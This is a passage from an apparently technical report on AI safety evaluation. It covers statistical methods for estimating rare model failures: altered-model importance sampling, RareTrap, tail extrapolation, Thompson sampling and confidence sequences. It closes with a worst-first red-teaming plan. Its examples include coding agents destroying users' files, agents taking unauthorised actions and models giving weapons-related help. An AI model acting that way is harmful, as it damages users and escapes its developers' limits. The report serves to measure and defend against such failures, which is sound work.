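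The judge's mistakes can distort the estimate more here than in direct sampling. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer with a weight of 1, that answer alone adds 0.002 to an estimate from 500 samples, which is 20 times the true probability in the example.

Angell and colleagues also used the method to test how much a request's wording matters. They had another model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to get past the safety training. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If users chose evenly among those 26 wordings, the average would be at least 0.7%. An accurate estimate for one wording therefore reveals very little about a region, and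 an evaluator should probably use extra tests to cover more wordings before using them to make each estimate more precise.

#### When the altered model fails in the wrong way

The method's main weakness is that the altered model may not fail in all the ways the original does. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. Suppose a coding agent can destroy a user's files by two routes, each with a probability of one in 200,000. The altered agent takes the first route half the time and the second one time in a million. In 500 runs the evaluator will almost certainly see only the first route and get a precise-looking estimate that is half the true value. If the second route appeared in one run, its weight would be 5, and the estimate would jump to about 1,000 times the true value.

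Yang and colleagues try to prevent this when they build the altered model. They retrain the original to make the failure more likely, but penalise it for moving too far from its usual behaviour, and they increase the penalty when a few answers start to dominate the weights. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs needs no examples of the failure to start from. This is useful because collecting examples of a very rare failure can be as hard as measuring its rate.

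They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than one in ten million in their most easily checked setting, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with retraining included. The estimates were still rough. When each used 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of them typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Even so, estimates this rough can help an evaluator tell a one-in-a-billion event from a one-in-a-million event. The events in the most easily checked setting concerned whether particular tokens appeared in the output, which a program can check without error. Deciding whether a response gives harmful help requires a judge, and no judge is likely to have an error rate as low as one in a billion.

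### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

A different approach uses near misses. If a failure lies at the extreme end of some scale, the evaluator can work towards it in stages. Let $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ be a series of increasingly severe events, each of which can happen only if the one before it does, with the failure itself as $F_m$. Then

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

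Six factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a million, and estimating each one takes only a few hundred tests. Engineers have used a version of this approach, called subset simulation, since 2001. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models in a method called RareTrap.

They studied two behaviours that waste computing power, extremely long answers and endless repetition. One of their estimates was for how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, produces at least 20,000 tokens:

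1. They sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to the 100 prompts behind those answers, and accepted a change only if the new answer also had at least 878 tokens. In the resulting set of 1,000, the longest tenth had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. They did the same again from the new top tenth, which raised the threshold to 8,118 tokens.
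4. In the final set, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about one in 3,000. It took 3,700 prompts, because each stage reused 100 from the stage before. Direct sampling with 3,700 prompts would have found about one such answer. If the prompts within each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need roughly 100,000 prompts to match it. The true error is larger, since many prompts are small variations of one another.

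RareTrap only requires sending prompts and reading the answers, so outside evaluators can use it on a commercial model. But the probabilities it estimates don't describe real use. The method has to make small changes to a prompt while tracking how probable each prompt is, and nobody knows how to do that for the messages people send. Eshra and colleagues instead draw 200 random numbers and convert them into a string of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small surrogate model. These strings are unlike anything a typical user would write, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

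The estimate depends on the surrogate, because changing the surrogate changes the mix of prompts. One Nemotron model produced an extremely long answer to 54.5% of the prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.93% of those built from another model's. Other estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues describe the figures as controlled reference measures, "not estimates of deployment prevalence". They are more useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts, where the rate of extremely long answers ranged from 0.4% to 100% across ten models. In terms of the running example, RareTrap can estimate a failure rate for an invented region, but the evaluator has no exposure to multiply it by.

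The evidence for the method's accuracy is also limited. Eshra and colleagues compared it with direct sampling in four cases, and the averages agreed, but they make no claim about much rarer events. The method needs a measure of how close an output is to the failure. Length works because an answer has to pass 8,000 tokens on its way to 20,000. An agent that deletes a database may do nothing unusual beforehand, leaving no near misses for the method to use.

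#### Splitting answers instead of prompts

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the answers to one fixed prompt. The original model writes many answers at once, and the evaluator pauses it at intervals to sort the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful. The evaluator then copies the ones that seem more likely to and drops some of the others. If the evaluator makes ten copies of an answer with a weight of 1/1,000, each copy gets a weight of 1/10,000, so the total stays the same. The estimated probability of a harmful answer is the total weight of the finished answers that are harmful. This estimate is right on average even if the sorting is useless, but poor sorting makes it very imprecise.

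They compared their method with Angell and colleagues' on a small story-writing model that continued one prompt with a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The altered model did so 45% of the time, but its estimates varied so much over 40 runs of 14,336 samples that it was only about 0.6 times as efficient as direct sampling. One would expect this from under-coverage. The best version of their own method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and another version was less than half as efficient.

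On three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates from the altered model were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% for the new method. This is weak evidence against Angell and colleagues. The altered model gave harmful answers at most 2.3% of the time, about as rarely as the original, so it was probably badly tuned. The failures were also fairly common, at rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, so direct sampling with the same number of answers would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%.

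The new method has a clearer advantage when the evaluator later changes the definition of harm. Liu, Didier and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story, which raised the true probability from about one in 23,000 to one in 3,500, and re-scored the stories they already had. The estimate from the altered model was 58% too low, because that model had been steered towards the original kind of failure. The new method's estimates were off by 1% to 14%.

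#### Estimates of zero

Other methods can miss a rare failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes one that repeatedly cuts an answer at a random point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and favours rewrites that score higher on the behaviour of interest. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues used it to study how often a very small story-writing model produces text that is hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

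Searches for rare inputs have the same problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compared importance sampling over inputs with extrapolation from a model's internal activity. For the rarest events, the input search often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of zero (Parulekar and Liu, 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*). Parulekar and Liu instead split the event into stages within the model's internal activity. They tested this on very small models, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It did better than the strongest earlier method on two of three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator looking for catastrophic failures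 may reasonably prefer overestimates, but should treat an estimate of zero from either method as a failed search.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues estimate how bad the worst input in a large deployment will be, using only the worst inputs in a small sample. Their method depends on the failure probability $p(x)$ being informative even when nothing fails. For example, two requests may both have produced only refusals, even though $p(x)$ is one in a thousand for one and one in a billion for the other.

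The evaluator first measures $p(x)$ for each of $m$ inputs and converts it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p(x))$, which rises with $p(x)$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of inputs that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at the top end:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

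The evaluator fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores. About one input in $n$ then scores above $-(\ln n + b)/a$, and converting that score back gives the forecast for the worst of $n$ inputs.

For example, suppose the fitted line puts the worst of 100 requests at a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 at $10^{-5}$. This tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by 5/6, and on a straight line each further tenfold increase does the same. The worst request's forecast failure probability is therefore about $10^{-4.17}$ for 10,000 requests and $10^{-3.47}$, or one in 3,000, for 100,000. The last figure is far higher than the failure probability of any request in the evaluation.

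Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures are right, the other 28% of forecasts missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

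The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Overestimating risk is the better error in a safety evaluation, but an evaluator who relied on these forecasts would still be falsely reassured when they were too low.

Measuring $p(x)$ by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so in most of these tests the researchers instead calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This understates the risk, because a model can give the same help in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or more answers per request and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the model would fail on the worst request more than half the time.

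They also tried using the forecasts to decide whether a red-teamer with a fixed budget should generate attacks with a cheap model or with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per attack. The forecasts picked the right model in 63% of 223 settings, a modest gain over the 54% from always picking the more common winner. When the choice made a difference of more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

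#### How the forecast has held up

Angell and colleagues removed the need for the shortcut by estimating $p(x)$ with their altered model. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easy test because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first and contained rewordings of the same requests.

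Forecasts did badly on a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). The paper used real WildChat prompts labeled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set only eight times as large.

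Schwarzer and Niekum explain why the method's forecasts can be too high or too low. The method treats the riskiest of 900 inputs as a one-in-901 input, but on the logarithmic scale used for the fit, that input is rarer on average. The line therefore tends to rise too steeply, which makes the forecast too high. The forecast can be too low if the true curve bends upwards beyond the sample, or if real use contains a rare and more dangerous kind of input that the sample lacks. If that kind makes up one request in 10,000, a sample of 900 has a 91% chance of missing it, while 90,000 requests would contain about nine.

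The first results may have looked better because Jones and colleagues generated all the requests for a given substance from the same instructions, so the sample and the larger set probably contained much the same kinds of request. Real users' requests are more varied. Jones and colleagues also assume that the mix of requests stays the same after release, though they warn that attackers may adapt.

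Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. A developer could try it, but an outside evaluator has to evaluate the model as it is.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model | Failure probability on given inputs | Access to the model's internals, and an accurate judge | The original model fails in ways the altered one rarely does |
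| RareTrap | Failure probability over artificial prompts | Ability to send prompts, and a graded scale | Failures that come without near misses |
| Tail extrapolation | Worst failure probability among many future inputs | Failure probabilities for hundreds of inputs typical of real use | A rare kind of input missing from the sample, or a tail that bends |

All of these methods require many answers relative to a 1,000-test budget. At 500 answers per request, testing the altered model would use up the budget on two requests, and measuring 900 requests for a tail forecast would take 450,000 answers. An automatic judge is therefore essential. In region C, the evaluator also has to keep the answers secure, since the altered model may produce the help that the tests are meant to prevent. Schwarzer and Niekum cite the danger of deliberately causing severe failures as a reason to extrapolate instead.

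If the evaluator only needs region C's average failure rate, it is better to take one answer from the altered model for each of 1,000 different requests and average the weighted results. This estimate is still right on average, and it covers 1,000 wordings instead of two, but it could be far too low if a few unusual wordings cause most of the failures.

Rare failures are harder to estimate in region D. A long unattended task can run to many thousands of tokens, so the importance weights would vary enormously. Unauthorised actions may occur without near misses, and running each of several hundred tasks hundreds of times would cost too much. For now, the evaluator probably has to settle for ordinary tests, and 300 of them without a failure would only support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

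## Changing the allocation as results arrive

The plans described so far depend on failure rates that the evaluator guesses before testing. Adaptive testing replaces some of those guesses with early results, which can save many tests. But early results are noisy, and an evaluator who acts on them has to analyse the data differently.

### A pilot and a second stage

Suppose the evaluator runs 50 pilot tests in each of the four regions, then divides the remaining 800 by Neyman's rule, using the pilot results to estimate the standard deviations. Region C fails 1% of the time, so there is about a 60% chance that all 50 of its pilot tests pass. If they do, and the evaluator puts the observed failure rate of zero into the rule, region C gets no more tests. If the aim is to estimate expected harm, the standard error is then at least 0.027, compared with 0.011 for the best plan.

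Region A is the bigger problem for estimating prevalence. There is a 95% chance that all 50 of its pilot tests pass, in which case it would get no more tests, even though it covers 90% of use. The standard error of the prevalence estimate would then be at least 0.40 percentage points, which is more than the prevalence itself.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, estimate a language model's accuracy by grouping its answers by the model's stated confidence and having people check some from each group. People first check ten answers per group. The researchers then estimate each group's error rate, adding half an error to the error count and one to the number of answers checked. They divide the remaining checks among the groups in proportion to each group's number of unchecked answers multiplied by its estimated standard deviation.

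With this correction, 50 clean tests in region C give an estimated failure rate of 0.5/51, or about 1%. This matches the true rate in region C, but 50 clean tests in region A would give the same estimate, and the true rate there is only 0.1%. The correction tends to lead to too much testing of regions with clean results, which is usually safer than too little.

If the pilot finds no failures in regions A and C, one in B and five in D, the corrected rule divides the 800 remaining tests as follows.

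| Aim | A | B | C | D | Standard error with all 1,000 tests | Standard error without the pilot | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (percentage points) | 680 | 104 | 14 | 2 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.132 |
| Expected harm | 160 | 245 | 339 | 56 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.011 |

The table includes figures without the pilot because simply pooling both stages gives a slightly biased estimate. The pilot results influence how many tests follow, and therefore how much weight the pilot gets in the average. Choi and colleagues avoid this by using the pilot only for the answers it covered. If a group has $N$ answers, of which the pilot checked $m$ and found $x$ errors, and the second stage finds an error rate of $\hat p_2$, the estimate for the group is

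$$\frac{x + (N-m)\,\hat p_2}{N}.$$

The size of the second sample is fixed once the pilot ends, and that sample is still drawn at random from the unchecked answers, so the estimate is right on average.

With billions of messages, $N$ is so large that the pilot contributes almost nothing to the estimate. For prevalence, this removes nearly all the benefit of the two-stage plan, since proportional allocation already achieves 0.166 without a pilot. For expected harm, the two-stage plan is still about four times as precise as proportional allocation. The evaluator can also make use of the pilot results by fixing their weight in advance, for example at a fifth in every region. The combined estimate is unbiased as long as that weight doesn't depend on the results.

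A pilot is worthwhile only if a better allocation would reduce the error substantially. In one of Choi and colleagues' simulations, with 200 human checks, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations, so a pilot could have reduced the error by at most 0.05 percentage points.

### Thompson sampling for a precise estimate

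Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, lets the evaluator react after every test, rather than only once as in a two-stage plan. The evaluator keeps a probability distribution over an unknown quantity for each region, draws one value at random from each distribution, and chooses the next test as if the drawn values were true.

*TS-Neyman* applies this to estimating an average. If region $i$ has had $n_i$ tests, one more reduces the variance of the prevalence estimate by

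$$\frac{e_i^2\sigma_i^2}{n_i} - \frac{e_i^2\sigma_i^2}{n_i+1} = \frac{e_i^2\sigma_i^2}{n_i(n_i+1)}.$$

If the evaluator knew each $\sigma_i$, always choosing the region with the largest reduction would give the best division at every budget, because each extra test in a region helps less than the one before. Since the evaluator doesn't know them, the method works as follows:

1. Run at least two tests in every region.
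2. For each region, combine the results with a weak prior to get a distribution over plausible values of $\sigma_i^2$.
3. Draw one value from each distribution and calculate the reduction it implies.
4. Run the next test in the region with the largest reduction, update that region's distribution and return to step 3.

A region with few tests has a wide distribution, so the value drawn from it is sometimes high and the region gets another test. The prior also has the same effect as the extra half failure. With one of the priors the researchers tried, the distribution after 50 tests without a failure is centred near 0.5/51, which gives almost the same variance as the corrected pilot.

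The method also works for expected harm if the evaluator multiplies $e_i$ by the region's severity. Suppose regions A and C have each had 50 clean tests and draw the same variance. One more test in A then reduces the variance of the prevalence estimate about 2,200 times as much as one more in C, but a test in C reduces the variance of the expected-harm estimate about 4.5 times as much as one in A.

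The researchers compared their method with the ideal allocation, which is Neyman allocation using the true standard deviations. One comparison used an invented population of 100,000 items in five groups, with error rates from 2% to 35%. The other used a classifier's mistakes in labelling real online comments, with the comments grouped by the classifier's confidence. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a multiple of the ideal allocation's, for budgets from 100 to 2,000.

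| Method | Invented population | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Pilot, then one reallocation, uncorrected | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Always the largest estimated reduction, uncorrected | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |

Figures below 1 are due to chance. The two uncorrected methods did much worse than equal allocation, which ignores the results. On the online comments, their disadvantage grew with the budget. A group whose first few items contain no errors has an estimated variance of zero, so these methods never test it again, however large the budget. With 2,000 tests, the method that always chose the largest estimated reduction gave 1,506 to the group where the classifier was least confident. The ideal was 703, and TS-Neyman gave it 695.

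The researchers prove that TS-Neyman approaches the ideal allocation as the number of tests grows. But the ideal allocation for estimating an average may give too few tests to a small group that matters for other reasons, so they recommend a minimum number of tests for each group. In the running example, Neyman allocation for estimating prevalence gives region D only seven tests.

### Thompson sampling for finding serious failures

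An evaluator who wants to find failures draws a plausible failure rate, rather than a variance, for each region, multiplies it by the region's severity, and tests the region with the highest product. The evaluator usually starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $k$ failures in $n$ tests of a region, the evaluator draws that region's failure rate from Beta$(1+k,\ 1+n-k)$.

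Suppose each region in the running example has had ten tests and the only failure was in region D. Regions C and D have the same severity, so the evaluator randomly draws a plausible failure rate for each and tests the region with the higher draw. C is chosen about 24% of the time. If C's next 40 tests also pass while D's record stays the same, the chance falls to about 3%. The evaluator tests a region less often as it keeps passing, but the chance of testing it never reaches zero.

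Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested this kind of rule on their 70 airline scenarios. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and another copy of GPT-4o played the customer. Instead of running new tests, they replayed the 824 recorded ones. Whenever a rule chose a scenario, it received one of that scenario's recorded results, in an order that the researchers shuffled afresh for each of 30 replays. They compared several rules:

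- Uniform testing goes through the scenarios in turn.
- The failure-rate rule usually picks the scenario with the highest observed failure rate, but one time in ten picks at random.
- The severity rule does the same, but multiplies the failure rate by the severity score.
- Thompson sampling without context follows the procedure above, with a separate distribution for each scenario.
- Thompson sampling with context adds the failure rate predicted from the scenario's features, which counts as much as two tests.

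The table compares their severity totals (the sum of the severity scores of all failures found) with the highest total possible from the same number of tests.

| Rule | 50 tests | 100 tests | 300 tests | 700 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Severity × failure rate | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson, no context | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
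| Thompson, with context | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 tests, Thompson sampling with context found 86% of the maximum, while uniform testing found 25%. The maximum is what an evaluator would find by knowing in advance which individual runs will fail, so even one who knew every scenario's exact failure rate could not count on reaching it.

Multiplying the observed failure rate by the severity score, a much simpler method than Thompson sampling, produced most of the gain and reached 82% on its own. Adding context features raised the severity total by about 5% with 50 tests and 3% with 100, but made no clear difference after that. The features help early because they are the only information about untested scenarios.

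Exploration mattered more with larger budgets. Thompson sampling with context and the severity rule did about equally well with 100 to 200 tests, but Thompson sampling scored 76 points of severity higher, or about 9%, with 300 tests and 46 points higher with 500. The severity rule always spends a tenth of its tests on random scenarios, whereas Thompson sampling explores less as it learns more.

The adaptive rules' advantage over uniform testing shrank from a factor of 3.5 with 50 tests to 2.4 with 300 and 1.2 with 700. This was partly because the tests replayed recorded runs. By 700 tests, the adaptive rules had used up nearly all the recorded failures and had to return to scenarios that never failed. A live agent could keep producing new runs of every scenario, so the advantage might last longer.

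GPT-4o failed often, which made it easy to learn from. If an agent fails only once in 100 tests, the first 50 would provide almost no information for a rule to use, so the rule would have to rely mostly on the severity scores and features.

#### Why 44 failures in 50 tests is not a failure rate

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury report each rule's cost and its failures per dollar, so multiplying the two gives the number of failures. With 50 tests, Thompson sampling with context found about 44 failures with an average severity of 4.9, while uniform testing found about 22 with an average severity of 2.9. The 3.5-fold advantage therefore comes from finding twice as many failures, which were on average 1.7 times as severe.

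The agent failed about 42% of the time in the full set of recorded tests, but 87% of the time in the adaptive results, because the adaptive rule kept returning to scenarios where the agent had already failed. The adaptive results alone would therefore overstate how often the agent fails. Even 42% is not the failure rate that customers would experience, since the 70 scenarios don't appear in proportion to real use.

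The 44 failures may also come from only a few distinct problems. Some scenarios had up to 17 recorded runs, so three scenarios could in principle account for all 44. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. An evaluator who wants variety could count only the first two or three failures in each scenario, which would steer the rule toward other scenarios. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn against treating a scenario as safe because an adaptive rule gave it few tests.

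### How adaptive testing biases averages

Calculating a separate failure rate for each region and weighting the rates by exposure removes the overestimate (87% against 42%) but introduces a smaller underestimate. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that if a rule favours whichever option has the higher average so far, each option's final average tends to be too low. (The proof also assumes that when the rule doesn't choose an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks.) An evaluator who shifts tests toward regions with higher observed failure rates will therefore, on average, observe too low a failure rate in each region.

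If the failure rate in a region's first tests is above the true rate by chance, the evaluator runs more tests there and the estimate falls back towards the true rate. If it is below the true rate, the evaluator moves on and never corrects the low estimate.

In an example from Nie and colleagues, an evaluator runs one test in each of two regions, then a third in whichever has the higher observed failure rate, with ties going to the first region. If the true failure rate in both regions is 50%, the average estimate for each is 43.75%.

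Abandoning regions can make the bias much larger. Suppose the evaluator runs 50 tests in region C and adds another 400 only if at least one of the 50 fails. If the evaluator pools all the tests, the estimated failure rate averages 0.46%, less than half the true 1%. Under the two-stage plan for expected harm with the extra half failure, the pooled estimate averages 0.98%, because region C always gets several hundred more tests.

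Stopping early can bias the estimate upwards. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the average is too high if testing stops once the average crosses an upper limit. An evaluator who tests region C until the first failure, then divides one by the number of tests, will estimate about 4.7% on average. If the rule is fixed in advance, such as stopping at the third failure, the evaluator can correct the bias exactly by leaving out the last test and its failure, then dividing two by the number of earlier tests.

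### Correcting for adaptive choices

A more general correction is to weight each result by the probability of choosing its region, as in importance sampling. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, gives the formula for regions. If the evaluator chooses region $i$ for test $t$ with probability $\pi_t(i)$, the result counts

$$\frac{e_i}{\pi_t(i)}$$

times. The probabilities can change after every test, as long as the evaluator fixes them before seeing the next result and every region in real use always has some chance of selection. Each weighted result is then right on average, and so is the mean of any fixed number of them.

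The evaluator has to record these probabilities during the evaluation. For Thompson sampling, this means repeating the random draws many times before each test and counting how often each region is chosen. A rule that always picks the region with the highest score gives the others a probability of zero, so weighting cannot correct the resulting bias.

Even Thompson sampling can produce unusable weights. After ten tests in each region, with one failure in D, region C has a 24% chance of selection, so a failure there would count as 0.019/0.24, or about 0.08 of a failure. Region A has less than a 1 in 500,000 chance, so a failure there would count as more than 450,000 failures. A defensive mixture prevents this by drawing a fixed share of the tests from real use throughout. If that share is a quarter, no result can count more than four times.

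Another way to reduce the noise is to predict each result from earlier ones and apply the weight only to the prediction error. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) sets out this estimator alongside the simple weighted one. Good predictions make the estimate more precise, while poor ones add noise but no bias, as long as they use only earlier results.

Ordinary confidence intervals can still fail, because a few large weights may dominate the total. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) address this in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* by giving less influence to results collected when the selection probability was very low. Their statistic approximately follows a bell curve in large samples, so the usual intervals work again. An evaluator with few failures may need a larger sample than the budget allows, so it would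 be safer to set aside part of the budget for an ordinary fixed sample. Nie and colleagues also tested held-out data as a remedy.

Adaptive educational exams choose questions by difficulty, and get around the problem by estimating an underlying ability rather than average accuracy. Jo and Wilson found that such a test could separate models with fewer questions. But one model had the same accuracy on two sets of tasks and a lower ability score on the easier set, so evaluators can't tell the failure rate in real use from an ability score.

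### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

Weighting corrects for uneven allocation of tests, but not for stopping based on the results. A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the evaluator calculates it once, after a number of tests fixed in advance. If the evaluator instead checks at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the interval excludes a particular value, the chance of excluding that value when it is the true one is about 14%. With ten checks, it is about 19%. According to *CELEUS* (2026), confidence intervals from adaptive test-selection methods are typically not designed for this kind of continuous checking.

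*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any point, for any reason.

A betting game can provide such a guarantee. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that region C's failure rate is below 1%. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each test, bets on a pass at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the bets lose money or break even on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who reaches 20 units can therefore stop testing and reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the failure rate is 1% or more.

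If the evaluator bets everything each time, every pass multiplies the money by 1/0.99, and it reaches 20 units after 299 passes, as in the rule of three. But a single failure leaves the evaluator with nothing. Betting half the money each time takes 595 passes, and each failure halves the money, which takes about 138 more passes to win back. With one failure, the evaluator would need about 734 tests in total, compared with 473 under a plan that fixes the number of tests in advance and allows one failure. Betting requires more tests because it lets the evaluator stop at any time.

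#### One interval or one for each region

Hait shows that the best allocation also depends on which guarantees the evaluator wants to keep while testing continues. For a single claim about all use, one confidence sequence is enough, and drawing tests from real use is simplest. If the evaluator needs a valid interval for every region at all times, and adds these intervals to get the overall one, the result is much wider than the single sequence would give. With four regions of equal size and variability, it is at least twice as wide, and matching the single sequence would take at least four times as many tests.

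The evaluator should then give each region tests roughly in proportion to $(e_i\sigma_i)^{2/3}$. In the running example, this gives 572, 307, 94 and 27 tests, compared with 680, 268, 45 and 7 under Neyman allocation. Region D gets about four times as many tests because a very wide interval for one region now adds directly to the total width.

### The best design for a release decision

Developers often need a decision about an update more than a precise estimate. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) studies how to decide whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither, up to a tolerance such as 5 percentage points. Another language model judges every answer cheaply, and people check some of the answers one at a time until the evidence is conclusive. The budget is the number of prompts that people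 check. The chance of a wrong decision is at most 5%, no matter when checking stops.

Neyman allocation assigns human checks mostly to prompts on which the judge is uncertain, since those contribute most to the variance. Zhou and colleagues show that this can be a slow way to reach a decision. Their test is also a betting game in which the money must never become negative, whatever the result of the next check, so the largest safe bet depends on the worst possible result.

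A prompt scores 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that a prompt's score is 1 and predicts 0.985 on average. If the true score is −1, the prediction is too high by 1.985. Under Neyman allocation, people check such a prompt about a sixth as often as one where the judge gives 1 and −1 a 40% chance each. Results from rarely checked prompts get more weight, so if people check this prompt a tenth as often as the average prompt, the error is multiplied by ten and the surprise counts as almost −20. The evaluator can then safely bet only about a twentieth of the money per unit of score. The bets have to stay this small even if no such surprise ever occurs, so the evidence accumulates slowly.

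Zhou and colleagues' design, called SOLD, sets a minimum rate of human checking for each prompt, in proportion to how far the truth could fall below the judge's prediction. In their simulations, which used the same betting test for every design, Neyman allocation needed on average 6.5 times as many human checks as SOLD. Uniform sampling needed 1.16 times as many when it used the judge's predictions to correct the estimate, and 2.45 times as many when it did not.

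Neyman allocation needed more checks when the judge was more accurate. The hardest case had 3,000 prompts, a true improvement of 7 points and a tolerance of 5. In that case, Neyman allocation needed 1,426 checks with a judge that was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 with one that was 99.9% accurate. SOLD needed 518 with the more accurate judge.

The researchers also replayed real updates, including four between older open models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Neyman allocation needed 9.5 times as many checks as SOLD on average, and uniform sampling that also used the judge needed 1.36 times as many. No method made a wrong decision in these replays.

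Neyman allocation still has the smallest variance for an estimate from a fixed number of checks. It does poorly here because it is combined with a test that must allow for the worst case at every step. SOLD is complicated, and uniform sampling with the judge's predictions comes fairly close to its performance. Hsu and Shekhar also found that uniform sampling sometimes gave narrower confidence sequences than their adaptive rules.

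An automatic grader might be almost certain that most answers in region C are harmless. A developer deciding whether an update is safe to release should still have people check a fair number of those answers, because one dangerous answer could change the decision.

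## Red-teaming the highest-risk regions first

Red-teaming uses the budget to search for failures, and each test can build on earlier ones. A red-teamer who gets a refusal can try something else, and one who gets a partly harmful answer can follow it up. Importance sampling also favours inputs that seem likely to cause failures, but the evaluator knows each input's chance of selection and can weight the results to correct for it. Nobody knows the chance that a red-teamer would think of a particular request, so red-teaming results can't be corrected this way. Red-teaming can therefore show that a failure is possible, but the share of attempts that succeed doesn't estimate the system's failure rate.

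### Ranking the dangers

A worst-first plan has four steps:

1. Rank the regions by how severe a failure would be and how likely one seems.
2. Look briefly at every region, then give most of the expert hours and automated attempts to the ones at the top.
3. When something fails, run more tests to see how severe the failure can get and what else triggers it.
4. Leave a region when more work there seems likely to uncover less severity than the same work elsewhere.

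Somebody who wants help with a weapon will send requests to region C however rare such requests are in ordinary use, so the ranking can leave out exposure. Multiplying the guessed failure rate by the severity gives 5 for region D, 0.5 for C, 0.3 for B and 0.002 for A, which moves D from third place to first. An evaluator might still start with region C, because its guessed failure rate of 0.5% is for ordinary requests, and a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

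### How developers have divided the effort

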